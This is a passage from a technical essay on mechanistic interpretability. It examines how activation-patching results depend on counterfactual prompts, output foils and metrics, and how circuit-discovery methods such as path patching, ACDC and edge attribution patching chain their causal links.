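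The same study does show how much the ablation method can matter. When the researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with counterfactual values, adding the band-specific connections raised Pythia-410m's accuracy on the original band by 45.0 percentage points. The gain was 36.1 points with mean ablation and 0.1 points with zero ablation. Zero ablation damaged the larger models so badly that their accuracy stayed near chance with or without the connections, so the 0.1-point gain doesn't mean the connections were useless.

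*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) varies both the inputs and the contrasts. Sun divided two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, and measured the importance of every connection in Gemma-2-2b for each subtask. The subtasks formed roughly five groups, with similar importance rankings within each group. For example, sums with a longer first number fell into a different group from sums with a longer second number.

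Sun took the clean and counterfactual prompts from the same subtask, so changing the number of digits could also change the differences that the prompt pairs exposed. The groups may therefore reflect different ways of adding, different contrasts, or both. Accuracy also differed between the groups, which supports the idea that the model handles them differently, but it doesn't separate the effect of the way of adding from the effect of the contrast on the circuits.

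Fixing the counterfactual for each input makes it easier to compare methods on the same task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) does this for its training, validation and test data, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). But fixed pairs don't make links from different tasks comparable, and even within a task they don't guarantee that the middle values match.

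### Averages over different prompt pairs

Researchers usually report the average effect over many prompt pairs. Two averages can suggest a chain that doesn't exist in any of the pairs.

Suppose there are 100 prompt pairs. In half of them, patching A moves B fully to its counterfactual value, but B has no effect on the output. In the other half, patching B moves the output fully, but patching A doesn't change B. No path from A to the output bypasses B.

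| Prompt pairs | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on the output | Effect of A through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 51–100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both average effects are 0.5, but A has no effect through B in any pair. Multiplying the averages would give 0.25. If both effects had come from the same 50 pairs, both averages would still be 0.5, but A's average effect through B would be 0.5. Northcott's uniformity requirement rules out treating such a mixed set as a single contrast, because some of its alternatives change the effect and others don't.

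Averages are more informative when the effects occur in nearly every pair. If both experiments use the same pairs, and A moves B fully in 90% of them and B moves the output fully in 90%, then both effects occur in at least 80%.

For effects that vary by degree, let $x$ be the effect of A on B in one pair and $y$ the effect of B on the output. If the two effects multiply within each pair, then the average effect of the chain is

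$$\overline{xy} = \bar{x}\,\bar{y}\,(1 + r\,V_x V_y)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between $x$ and $y$ across the pairs, and $V_x$ and $V_y$ are their standard deviations divided by their means. In the table, $V_x = V_y = 1$ and $r = -1$, so the average effect is zero.

Real effects also vary across inputs. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching scores for the connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. If both links varied that much, the chain's true average effect would lie between 0.75 and 1.25 times the product of the two links' averages. However, these scores measure effects on the output, and the effects of one site on another may vary more or less. When a faster method estimated the scores from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Part of that spread is estimation error, but if two links varied that much, the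 product of their averages could be well above zero even if the chain's average effect were zero.

The correction requires both effects for each pair. If one link comes from order-swap prompts and the other from role-swap prompts, the researcher can calculate two averages, but no pair gives both effects for the same comparison, so no value of $r$ would justify multiplying the averages.

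## When the links use different output comparisons

So far, the output score has nearly always been the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", but a researcher could also compare "Mary" with another word. Two experiments that use the same prompts and patch the same values can rank components differently because they compare "Mary" with different words.

### Two patches and two foils

Suppose that on the clean prompt, a model gives "Mary" a logit of 5, "John" 3 and "table" 0. A researcher noises two components, H and G, one at a time.

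| Run | Mary | John | table | Mary − John | Mary − table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| H patched | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| G patched | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When the difference is measured against "John", H has no effect on it and G lowers it by 2. Measured against "table", H lowers it by 2 and G by 1. The ranking of G and H reverses even though nothing inside the model has changed.

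H's clean value adds 2 to the logits of both names compared with its counterfactual value, which helps the model produce a name rather than another kind of word. G's clean value adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 1 from that of "John", so it mainly helps the model choose between the names.

Using different output comparisons can break a chain even when the middle values match. Suppose patching an earlier component, A, changes H in exactly the way the second link tests, and this change affects the model's choice between "Mary" and "table" but not its choice between "Mary" and "John". A researcher who shortens the second result to "H affects the answer Mary" may wrongly conclude that A helps the model choose "Mary" rather than "John" through H. The second link supports only a conclusion about "Mary" rather than "table".

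The foil can also change unnoticed if the researcher defines it by its role in the sentence. With the role-swap prompt, "the correct name minus the other name" means "Mary" minus "John". With the third-name prompt, in which Anna gives the drink, a script might treat the giver as the wrong answer and compute "Mary" minus "Anna" under the same label.

### Converting between foils

When two results come from the same patch, the researcher can convert from one foil to another. Let $d_M$, $d_J$ and $d_t$ be the changes that the patch makes to the logits of "Mary", "John" and "table". The effect on any logit difference is the change in one logit minus the change in the other, so

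$$\underbrace{d_M - d_t}_{\text{Mary − table}} = \underbrace{(d_M - d_J)}_{\text{Mary − John}} + \underbrace{(d_J - d_t)}_{\text{John − table}}$$

For H the numbers are −2 = 0 + (−2), and for G they are −1 = −2 + 1. The identity holds no matter how nonlinear the network is, because all three effects come from the same pair of runs.

To get the effect against "table" from the effect against "John", the researcher also needs the effect on "John" minus "table", or the logits themselves. Saving every logit at the answer position lets anyone later compute the effect for a foil the original study didn't consider. Log-probabilities work equally well, since the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals their logit difference.

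The conversion also works for averages over prompts, if all the averages cover the same prompts. It works for a group of foils too, if the score subtracts their average logit. With "John" and "table" as joint foils, H's effect is −1 and G's is −1.5.

Adding effects on different output comparisons does not work across different patches. Adding G's effect on "Mary" minus "John" to H's effect on "John" minus "table" gives −4, but neither patch lowers "Mary" minus "table" by more than 2. The same problem arises if both results come from one site but use different replacement values, clean prompts or patching directions. Saved logits can be used to correct a mismatch between foils, but not one between middle values.

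### Scores that do not convert

Normalised scores don't show the quantities that the identity adds. Suppose the counterfactual run gives logits of 3 for "Mary", 5 for "John" and 0 for "table". The table gives the share of each gap that each patch removes.

| Comparison | Clean | Counterfactual | Gap | Share removed by H | Share removed by G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary − John | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
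| Mary − table | 5 | 3 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| John − table | 3 | 5 | −2 | −100% | 50% |

The shares in the first and third rows don't add up to the share in the second. For H, they add up to −100% rather than 100%, and for G to 100% rather than 50%. Multiplying each share by its gap recovers the raw effects, which do add up. But if a paper reports only the average of many prompts' shares, the average gap isn't enough to recover the raw effects.

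The probability of "Mary" has no single foil, because it depends on the logits of every token. For a small patch, the change in this probability, $P_M$, is approximately

$$\Delta P_M \approx P_M(1 - P_M)\left(d_M - \sum_{j \neq M} \frac{P_j}{1 - P_M}\, d_j\right)$$

The sum averages the changes in the other tokens' logits, weighted by how likely each token is, so the foil is in effect a mixture of all the other tokens. If the example's three tokens were the whole vocabulary, the mixture would be about 95% "John" and 5% "table" in the clean run. On a prompt where "table" was the main competitor, the same metric would mostly compare "Mary" with "table".

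Differences between two tokens' probabilities still add, but they are not logit differences, and each depends on the logits of all the other tokens. A researcher who has both probabilities can recover the logit difference by taking the logarithm of their ratio. The change in the probability of "Mary" alone is not enough to recover it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It combines the changes in all the tokens into one number, which is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show the direction of a change. A patch that makes the model more confident in "Mary" and a patch that makes it less confident can have the same KL divergence from the clean run. Accuracy discards even more, because it records only whether the right answer has the highest score.

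| Measure, with a three-token vocabulary | H patched | G patched |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Mary (clean run: 88%) | 84% | 50% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Highest-scoring token | Mary | Mary and John tie |

All three measures make G look more important. They agree with the comparison against "John" because "table" has a very low probability, not because G matters more for every foil.

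*When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses the correct token's logit as its score for multiple-choice questions, without subtracting another token's logit. This score rises even if a patch raises every logit equally. A researcher who has saved all the logits can check whether those of the other options rose too.

### How much the metric matters in practice

Zhang and Nanda compared probability, the logit difference and KL divergence on the two-name task in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the prompt by swapping a name or adding noise, then restored one head at a time. Both corruptions used the same foil, taken from the swapped prompt. The table shows how many they detected of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit.

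| Metric | Steering heads, name swap | Steering heads, noise | Negative heads, name swap | Negative heads, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Logit difference | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| KL divergence | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

With name swaps, the metrics differed here only in that probability missed the second negative head. A simple calculation suggests why. When the logit difference is −3 and only the two names compete, the correct name has a probability of 4.7%. Raising the difference by 1.4 adds about 12 percentage points, but lowering it by 1.4 removes only 3.5, because the probability is already close to zero. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it can detect components that hurt performance.

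With noise, head 0.10 also had a harmful effect when measured by either probability or KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps with the task. The harmful effect was smaller when measured by logit difference.

These differences are small. Each involves only one head, and the threshold for detection depends on how widely each metric's scores vary. In another test, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the kind of corruption mattered more than the metric. Noise produced a clear peak in the effect of MLPs around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects, and Zhang and Nanda found this difference with every metric they used. They didn't vary the foil, so their comparison provides little evidence of how often a new foil would change the ranking of heads.

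### Contrastive explanations of model predictions

Other researchers have varied the foil, mostly to find out which parts of the input matter rather than which internal sites. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, studied a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Models often predict entailment when all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. The researchers removed the information about this overlap from the model's final internal vector, as far as a linear method could find it, and measured the change in

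$$\frac{P_{\text{fact}}}{P_{\text{fact}} + P_{\text{foil}}}$$

Here the fact is the label the model predicted. When the model predicted entailment, the score fell by 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil but by only 0.006 with "contradiction". Overlap therefore seems to help the model rule out "neutral" but not "contradiction". This fits the data, in which the model labelled only 6.3% of the overlapping pairs neutral and 29.2% contradictory.

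The size of the gap between the two scores is harder to interpret. Jacovi and colleagues' measure depends only on the logit difference between the two labels, but it changes less for the same change in logit difference when the model strongly prefers one label. In the three-token example, patching H lowers both "Mary" minus "table" and "John" minus "table" by 2, but the measure would fall by 0.04 for "Mary" and "table" and by 0.22 for "John" and "table". Part of the gap between 0.433 and 0.006 could therefore come from different logit differences before patching.

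In a second test, the model predicted people's professions from short biographies, and the researchers masked names and pronouns. When the model had predicted "paralegal", masking reduced its preference for "paralegal" over "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points, over "accountant" by 1.2 and over "composer" by 0.02. About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women, compared with 38% of the attorneys. So whether the model appears to use gender cues depends heavily on which profession "paralegal" is compared with.

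Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the idea to next-word prediction, which has tens of thousands of possible foils. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". The word "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours "barking" over "walking". Without a foil, the method attributes the prediction mostly to the last word, "from", which helps to explain the "-ing" ending but not the choice of verb.

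One of their methods erases an input word and measures the change in the target's score minus the change in the foil's. This difference has the same form as a patching effect on a logit difference, so for raw logits it adds across foils in the same way. Another method sums the absolute values of a gradient's entries, which removes their signs, so its scores don't add.

They also grouped 10,000 foils by the input words that distinguished each one from the target. Foils with similar grammar or meaning often fell into the same group. For the target "black", one group contained mostly other colours and another contained words like "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". This suggests that swapping one colour foil for another would often change the explanation less than swapping a colour for a word like "Chinese". But the groups describe only the influence of input words, so two foils in the same group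 could still depend on different heads.

Ten graduate students then tried to predict which of two words GPT-2 would prefer, over 4,000 trials in total.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient method, no foil | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient method, with foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

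Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive explanations did significantly better, but accuracy rose by only about 1.5 points. The task also favoured the contrastive explanations, since the students had to choose between two words and these explanations were about the same two words.

A later study, *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023), found less difference between explanations with and without a foil. It compared them on four text-classification datasets, using three kinds of model in three sizes each and three methods for scoring input words. The two kinds of explanation agreed closely and matched human annotators' explanations equally well, though the human annotations covered only 100 of the biographies.

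This is evidence that an explicit foil often makes little practical difference in classification. The labels sometimes already fix the foil. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", explaining "positive" means explaining why the output was "positive" rather than "negative". Jacovi and colleagues also found that an explanation without a foil usually matched one of their contrastive explanations, which may mean that it had an implicit foil. Next-word prediction has many more alternatives, so there is less reason to expect different researchers to have the same foil in mind.

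### Choosing a foil and keeping it fixed

The two-name task has an obvious foil, but most text doesn't. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for foils in models' errors on four standard benchmarks. Their method subtracts the logit of a correct alternative from the logit of the wrong token, then works backwards through the layers to divide this difference among internal states and input words. It needs a foil but no counterfactual prompt, which would be hard to construct for many real errors.

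Tan and colleagues first located the earliest token at which the model's answer went wrong. Four language models proposed this token, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two agreed. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that put the answer back on a correct path when substituted. They also required a logit difference greater than 1, so that the model had clearly preferred the wrong token.

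These rules produced usable pairs for roughly a fifth of the 926 failures: 17.0% of those on a benchmark of long agent tasks, about 20% of those on instruction following and on coding, and 40.7% of those on mathematics. A looser rule would have produced more pairs, but with foils that might not lead to a correct answer. Even with these strict pairs, the method was informative in only some cases.

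Another approach is to limit the possible answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this in experiments that train models to predict the results of patching. In one pair, the prompts begin "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Both then include an instruction to answer with one item from the same list, which includes France, Italy, some other countries and "unknown".

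With the shared list, "France rather than Italy" is an available comparison in both runs. The list also makes a patch less likely to just change the kind of word that begins the model's answer. But the list alone doesn't fix the foil. Li and colleagues recorded whether the model's most likely answer changed and, if so, to what. A change from France to Italy and a change from France to "unknown" both count as changes, so a chain would have to use the new answer to tell them apart. If the most likely answer stays the same, the outcome doesn't show whether the patch brought another option closer, but saving the logits of all the options would.

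Listing the answers can also give the model another way to do the task. Li and colleagues patched tokens in both the list and the sentence. In the training examples they kept for Llama-3.1-8B, patching the original answer's token in the list at layers 8 to 15 changed the output in 1,266 cases and left it unchanged in 52. They had filtered the examples to balance the outcomes, so these counts don't measure how often patching changes the output, but they show that the model can use the list. A chain found with the list may therefore not apply when the model completes the sentence without it.

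After training on such examples, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome of patches to itself 64.0% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the outcomes for Qwen 54.1% of the time. Without this training, Qwen was correct only 5.0% of the time.

### When the outcome is an activation

The outcome in the link from A to B is a change in B's activation rather than a choice between tokens, so there is no foil. The comparison is between B's clean value, $b$, and its value after the patch, $b^*$. Contrastive explanation methods don't necessarily cover this case. Jacovi and colleagues, for instance, explain why a model chose one label over another, and explicitly leave aside why a neuron took a particular value.

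There are several ways to turn the change from $b$ to $b^*$ into a number, and the three-token example can show how they differ. Suppose H and G now affect the output only through B, which has two parts, $b_1$ and $b_2$. Let the logit for "Mary" be $b_1 + b_2$, the logit for "John" $b_1 - b_2$, and the logit for "table" 0. Increasing $b_1$ raises the logits for both names, while increasing $b_2$ raises the logit for "Mary" and lowers the logit for "John". The clean value of B is (4, 1), which gives the clean logits of 5, 3 and 0.

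| | H patched | G patched |
|---|---|---|
| New value of B | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Size of the change | 2 | 1 |
| Change in $b_1$ | −2 | 0 |
| Change in $b_2$ | 0 | −1 |
| Effect on Mary − John | 0 | −2 |
| Effect on Mary − table | −2 | −1 |

H affects B twice as strongly as G does, measured by the size of the change in B. But size alone doesn't determine which value of B to insert when testing the second link. A change of size 1 could take B from (4, 1) to (4, 0), which lowers "Mary" minus "John" by 2, to (4, 2), which raises it by 2, or to (5, 1), which leaves it the same.

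A projection measures the change along one chosen direction, such as $b_1$ or $b_2$ in the table. The second link can use this number if it patches B only along the same direction and leaves the rest of B at its clean value. The probe-direction patches in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* work this way. The resulting chain concerns only B's component along that direction. If the chosen direction were $b_2$, the projection would be zero for H, and the chain would miss H's effect on "Mary" minus "table". A probe can also find a direction that contains information the later layers don't use, so the researcher still has to run the second link.

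The researcher can also choose the direction to suit the foil. Jacovi and colleagues do this for a model's final vector by subtracting the output weights for the foil from those for the fact. Any change at right angles to this direction does not affect the logit difference. In the example, the corresponding weights on $(b_1, b_2)$ are (0, 2) for "Mary" minus "John" and (1, 1) for "Mary" minus "table". Multiplying each part of the change in B by its weight and adding the results gives the last two rows of the table.

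So the first link depends on the foil through the choice of direction. If a researcher measures that link using the weights for "table" and then measures the second link against "John", the output comparisons don't match, even though the first experiment never measured the output. For an earlier site, the researcher can use the gradient of the logit difference as the direction, but it is reliable only for changes small enough that the later layers respond almost linearly.

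To measure the change in B by its effect on a logit difference, the researcher must insert the whole of $b^*$ into a clean run. This is value matching, so the result is already A's indirect effect through B. Multiplying it by a separate score for B would count the second link twice. If the researcher saves all the logits, the same run gives the effect for every foil.

This number isn't enough if the next link goes from B to another site, C. Two changes in B can have the same effect on "Mary" minus "John" and still change C differently, so the researcher needs to save the full value of $b^*$ and insert it when measuring C. This is simpler if B is a single feature, like the layer-3 feature whose inputs Mueller traced, because its activation is one number and the next experiment can set the feature to that value.

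## How circuit-discovery methods join their links

A circuit diagram shows components joined by arrows, which researchers call edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,000 edges. To test an edge from A to B, most methods change what A sends to B and measure the final output, without measuring B. Each edge is therefore a claim about the output, even though it is natural to read it as "A affects B" and a series of edges as a chain.

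### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out which heads influence which. A head can receive an influence in three ways: through its queries, its keys or its values. It sets its attention weights by matching a query from the current position against keys from that position and earlier ones. The values are the information that it then copies. (In this sense they are one of the head's inputs, not the values of a site.)

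Suppose we want to know whether head A influences the output through head B's query. The method takes four runs:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save A's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt with A's output at its counterfactual value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. The MLPs respond as usual. Save the query that B would compute.
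4. Run the clean prompt again, changing only B's query to the saved one. Let everything after B respond, and record the logit difference.

Run 3 freezes the other heads, so A's change can't reach B through a third head. Run 4 returns A to its clean value, so A's change can't affect the score by a route that bypasses B. Run 4 also inserts exactly the query that the patch to A produced, which is value matching. A single path-patching experiment therefore tests the chain from A through B's query to the output, but it doesn't show which route the change takes after B.

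### The two-name circuit, link by link

Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the logits to the earliest heads in their circuit. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit runs forwards as follows:

- Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record at "went" that the token before it was "John".
- Induction heads at the second "John" use this record to find "went". Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend directly to the first one. Both groups write information about where the earlier "John" was.
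- Steering heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which the paper calls S-Inhibition heads, carry this information to the last token. It makes the name movers attend less to "John".
- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Every path-patching link in this circuit, even those between two heads, uses the same counterfactual distribution and the same score. The counterfactual prompts replace the original two names with three unrelated ones, and the score is the change in the final logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

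| Link | Where the change arrives | What the run tests after that |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Keys at "went" | All routes from the induction heads to the output |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads to steering heads | Values at the second "John" | All routes from the steering heads to the output |
| Steering heads to name movers | Queries at the last token | All routes from the name movers to the output |
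| Name movers to logits | Final residual stream | Nothing further |

The experiments on the two links use matching prompts and output comparisons, but the values at the shared steering heads differ. To test the link from the steering heads to the name movers, Wang and colleagues gave the steering heads their outputs from a full run on the three-name prompt. When they tested the link into the steering heads, those heads produced whatever output resulted from changing one earlier head. Each experiment is a sound chain on its own, but none followed one change from a duplicate-token head through a steering head and a name mover with the other routes held fixed.

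Another set of experiments in the same paper indicates how much this matters. Wang and colleagues suspected that the steering heads send two signals, the position of the first "John" and the repeated name itself. They patched the steering heads with outputs from prompts that changed one signal at a time, and measured the logit difference.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
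|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to a sum:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the exchanged name. The average error is 7% of the unpatched logit difference.

They then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads in the same way. Changing the position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the steering heads caused. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The early heads therefore supply the position signal, and the name signal must come mostly from elsewhere.

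The three-name prompts don't separate the two signals. If the prompts remove both, so that $p$ and $t$ are zero, the formula attributes 2.31 / 3.30, or 70%, of the lost logit difference to position. A reader who joined the three-name links would also credit the early heads with the other 30%. This estimate is rough because the experiments never set $p$ to zero.

The position experiments fix the contrast, but patching the heads could affect everything after them, including heads outside the circuit, so the route remains open. The path-patching experiments fix part of the route but use a broader contrast. Together they are good evidence that position information passes from the early heads through the steering heads to the output, although neither set establishes this alone.

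Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced every head outside it with yet another value, the head's average output on three-name prompts, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This tested the set of heads end to end but not the connections between them, because the remaining heads could still influence each other along any connection. Makou and colleagues found that the extra connections can make a large difference. On their copying task, keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components raised its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the discovery method had selected.

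### Testing a set of whole paths

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method from single links to complete paths from the input to the output. They also reversed the patch, leaving the paths hypothesized to be important at their clean values and feeding the counterfactual input to all the others. They then checked whether the output stayed the same.

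To give one path a different input from the rest, they write out the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to the residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

There are four paths from $x$ to the output, so the expanded version has four inputs:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

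To test the hypothesis that $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$, we set $x_3$ to the counterfactual input and leave the other three inputs clean. $f_0$ still contributes directly to the output through $x_1$, but $f_1$ now receives the result of $f_0$ on the counterfactual input. If the output changes, the hypothesis is wrong.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to two induction heads in a small transformer without MLPs. An induction head helps a model repeat a sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, it promotes "athan". The simplest account of these heads is that their values depend only on the token they copy, their queries only on the current token, and their keys only on a single previous-token head. The researchers used random passages from the same collection of web text as counterfactual inputs and measured the absolute change in the model's loss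 on the actual next token.

The three claims explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the two heads' effect when tested separately, but only 28.2% when tested together. The separate results were higher because each test left the other two kinds of input intact. The separate figures don't determine the joint one. Multiplying them gives 17%, and adding up the unexplained shares gives more than 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in several rounds, including some for a behavior they call parroting, in which one head copies tokens that tend to recur. The final set explained 73.5%.

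This framework tests each path only as part of a set. A set may pass the test while missing paths that do the same job as those it includes. The result also depends on the counterfactual, as in any patching experiment. In GPT-2 small, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", after which the model usually writes another number. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%. Giving the head a prompt with a different number left the probability at 88.0%. Both prompts contain a number, so the head may help the model recognise that one is present.

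### ACDC removes edges one at a time

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with all the edges and works backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one by one, replacing the value each edge carries with the sender's value on the counterfactual prompt. After each replacement, it compares the reduced graph's output with the full model's, usually by KL divergence. It removes the edge permanently if the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, and restores it otherwise.

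ACDC kept 68 edges when run on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

ACDC's backward order helps with chaining because ACDC has finished pruning the edges after B by the time it tests the edge from A to B. A change in B can therefore reach the output only along the surviving edges. If only one route survives, from B through C to the output, testing the edge from A to B tests that entire route, and B and C take whatever values the change produces. If several routes survive, the test covers them jointly.

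ACDC changes the background as it searches. Each test leaves earlier removals in place, so more and more of the network has counterfactual values. Suppose B works normally if it receives clean information from either P or Q. If ACDC starts with P, it replaces what P sends, finds no change and removes that edge. It then replaces what Q sends, finds that the behaviour breaks, and keeps that edge. If it had started with Q, it would have kept P instead. So Q matters here only when P has its counterfactual value. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of a component's inputs affected their results.

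The algorithm also doesn't retest edges after the background changes. An edge near the output passed its test when nearly all the earlier components were clean, but many of those components aren't clean in the finished graph. The threshold doesn't guarantee that the finished graph works either, because removing 30,000 edges that each add just under 0.01 to the divergence could add almost 300 in total. Researchers therefore have to test the finished graph as a whole.

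The metric and the replacement values also affect which edges a method keeps. When ACDC scored edges by logit difference on the two-name task, it missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit. When it used KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. On two small transformers built with Tracr, ACDC performed poorly with counterfactual values but recovered the whole circuit when it replaced activations with zeros.

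### Gradient approximations

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the edge effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score each edge by

$$(e' - e)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

where $e$ is what the edge carries on the clean prompt, $e'$ is what it carries on the counterfactual prompt, and $L$ is the output score. They calculate the gradient in the clean run, average the scores over prompt pairs, and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

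Unlike ACDC, EAP measures every edge against the same background, the clean run. But neighbouring edges still use different contrasts at the node they share. The score for the edge from A to B depends on how B would respond to a change in A, while the score for the edge from B to C uses the entire difference in B's output between the two prompts. A path through the finished graph is therefore a series of separate estimates.

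The gradient also alters the contrast within each edge. It measures the effect of a tiny change from the clean value, and the formula scales that effect up to the full distance between the two values. If the output responds differently farther from the clean value, the estimate will be wrong.

The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and counterfactual runs. If only one site changes between its clean and counterfactual values, this average gives the exact effect, apart from the error from using a limited number of points. In practice, the rest of the network usually changes too. For example, in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), each intermediate run applies every patch partially. The following invented examples show the difference for a site $b$. In the last row, another site, $g$, changes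 with $b$.

| Output score | Change in the sites | Actual fall from noising $b$ | Gradient at the clean value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b^2$ | $b$ from 1 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The smaller of $b$ and 1 | $b$ from 3 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $b \times g$ | $b$ and $g$ from 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, integrated gradients correct an overestimate and recover an effect that the simple gradient misses. In the last row, noising $b$ lowers the score by 1, but denoising $b$ leaves it unchanged because $g$ is still 0. Integrated gradients give $b$ the average of these two effects, 0.5. The attribution scores for $b$ and $g$ then add up to the total fall of 1, but the one for $b$ equals neither its noising effect nor its denoising effect. A researcher who joins an EAP-IG edge to an ordinary patching result may therefore be mixing backgrounds.

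Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The match was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the estimates were on average about twice the real effects. EAP also can't use KL divergence from the clean run as its score, because the divergence is at its minimum there and every gradient is zero. Even so, EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, so poor estimates can evidently still rank edges well enough to find most of a circuit.

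A chain may fail even when a method finds most of the circuit. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-found two-name circuit recovered 0% of the model's performance. On a subject-verb agreement task, the EAP circuit with about 250 edges overlapped more with the circuit from real patching than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it performed much worse. It probably lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP.

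EAP-IG is now among the standard methods. According to Makou and colleagues (2026), its version that moves gradually from one input to the other has the best average result on the MIB benchmark. Researchers still use ACDC, as Makou and colleagues did for their 75 circuits. Some other recent methods learn which edges to keep by optimising the whole selection at once, while others trace the flow of information in a single run without patching. The methods that optimise the whole selection evaluate the edges as a set, without testing each one separately.

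Sun takes the opposite approach and keeps a score for every edge, measured by patching that edge alone, so each score is explicitly a separate claim. But Sun also builds ordinary circuits from the 200 highest-scoring components, and the scores don't show that these components form a working chain.

### Sparse feature circuits

Attention heads and MLPs often do several things at once, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses features as the nodes instead. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. One use of these circuits is to help a classifier generalise better by removing features that a person judges irrelevant to its task.

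The method takes replacement values from the paired prompt when there is one, and otherwise sets features to zero. Zero is a more reasonable replacement for a feature than for a head's output, since most features are inactive on most inputs.

Testing hundreds of thousands of features individually would take too long, so this method also relies on gradients. To a linear approximation, the effect of an earlier feature $u$ on the output score $m$ through a later feature $d$ is

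$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u' - u)$$

The last two factors estimate how much $d$ changes when $u$ goes from its clean value to its replacement, $u'$. The first factor converts this change into an effect on the output. The middle contrast therefore matches within the edge, to the extent that the linear approximation is accurate. As Mueller notes, every edge in Marks and colleagues' circuits represents influence on the output.

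### A second circuit for an internal feature

The Pythia-70M circuit for predicting "4" after a numbered list is one example. Marks and colleagues found that it combines two mechanisms. One copies elements from earlier in the text, and the other works through the layer-3 feature whose inputs Mueller later traced.

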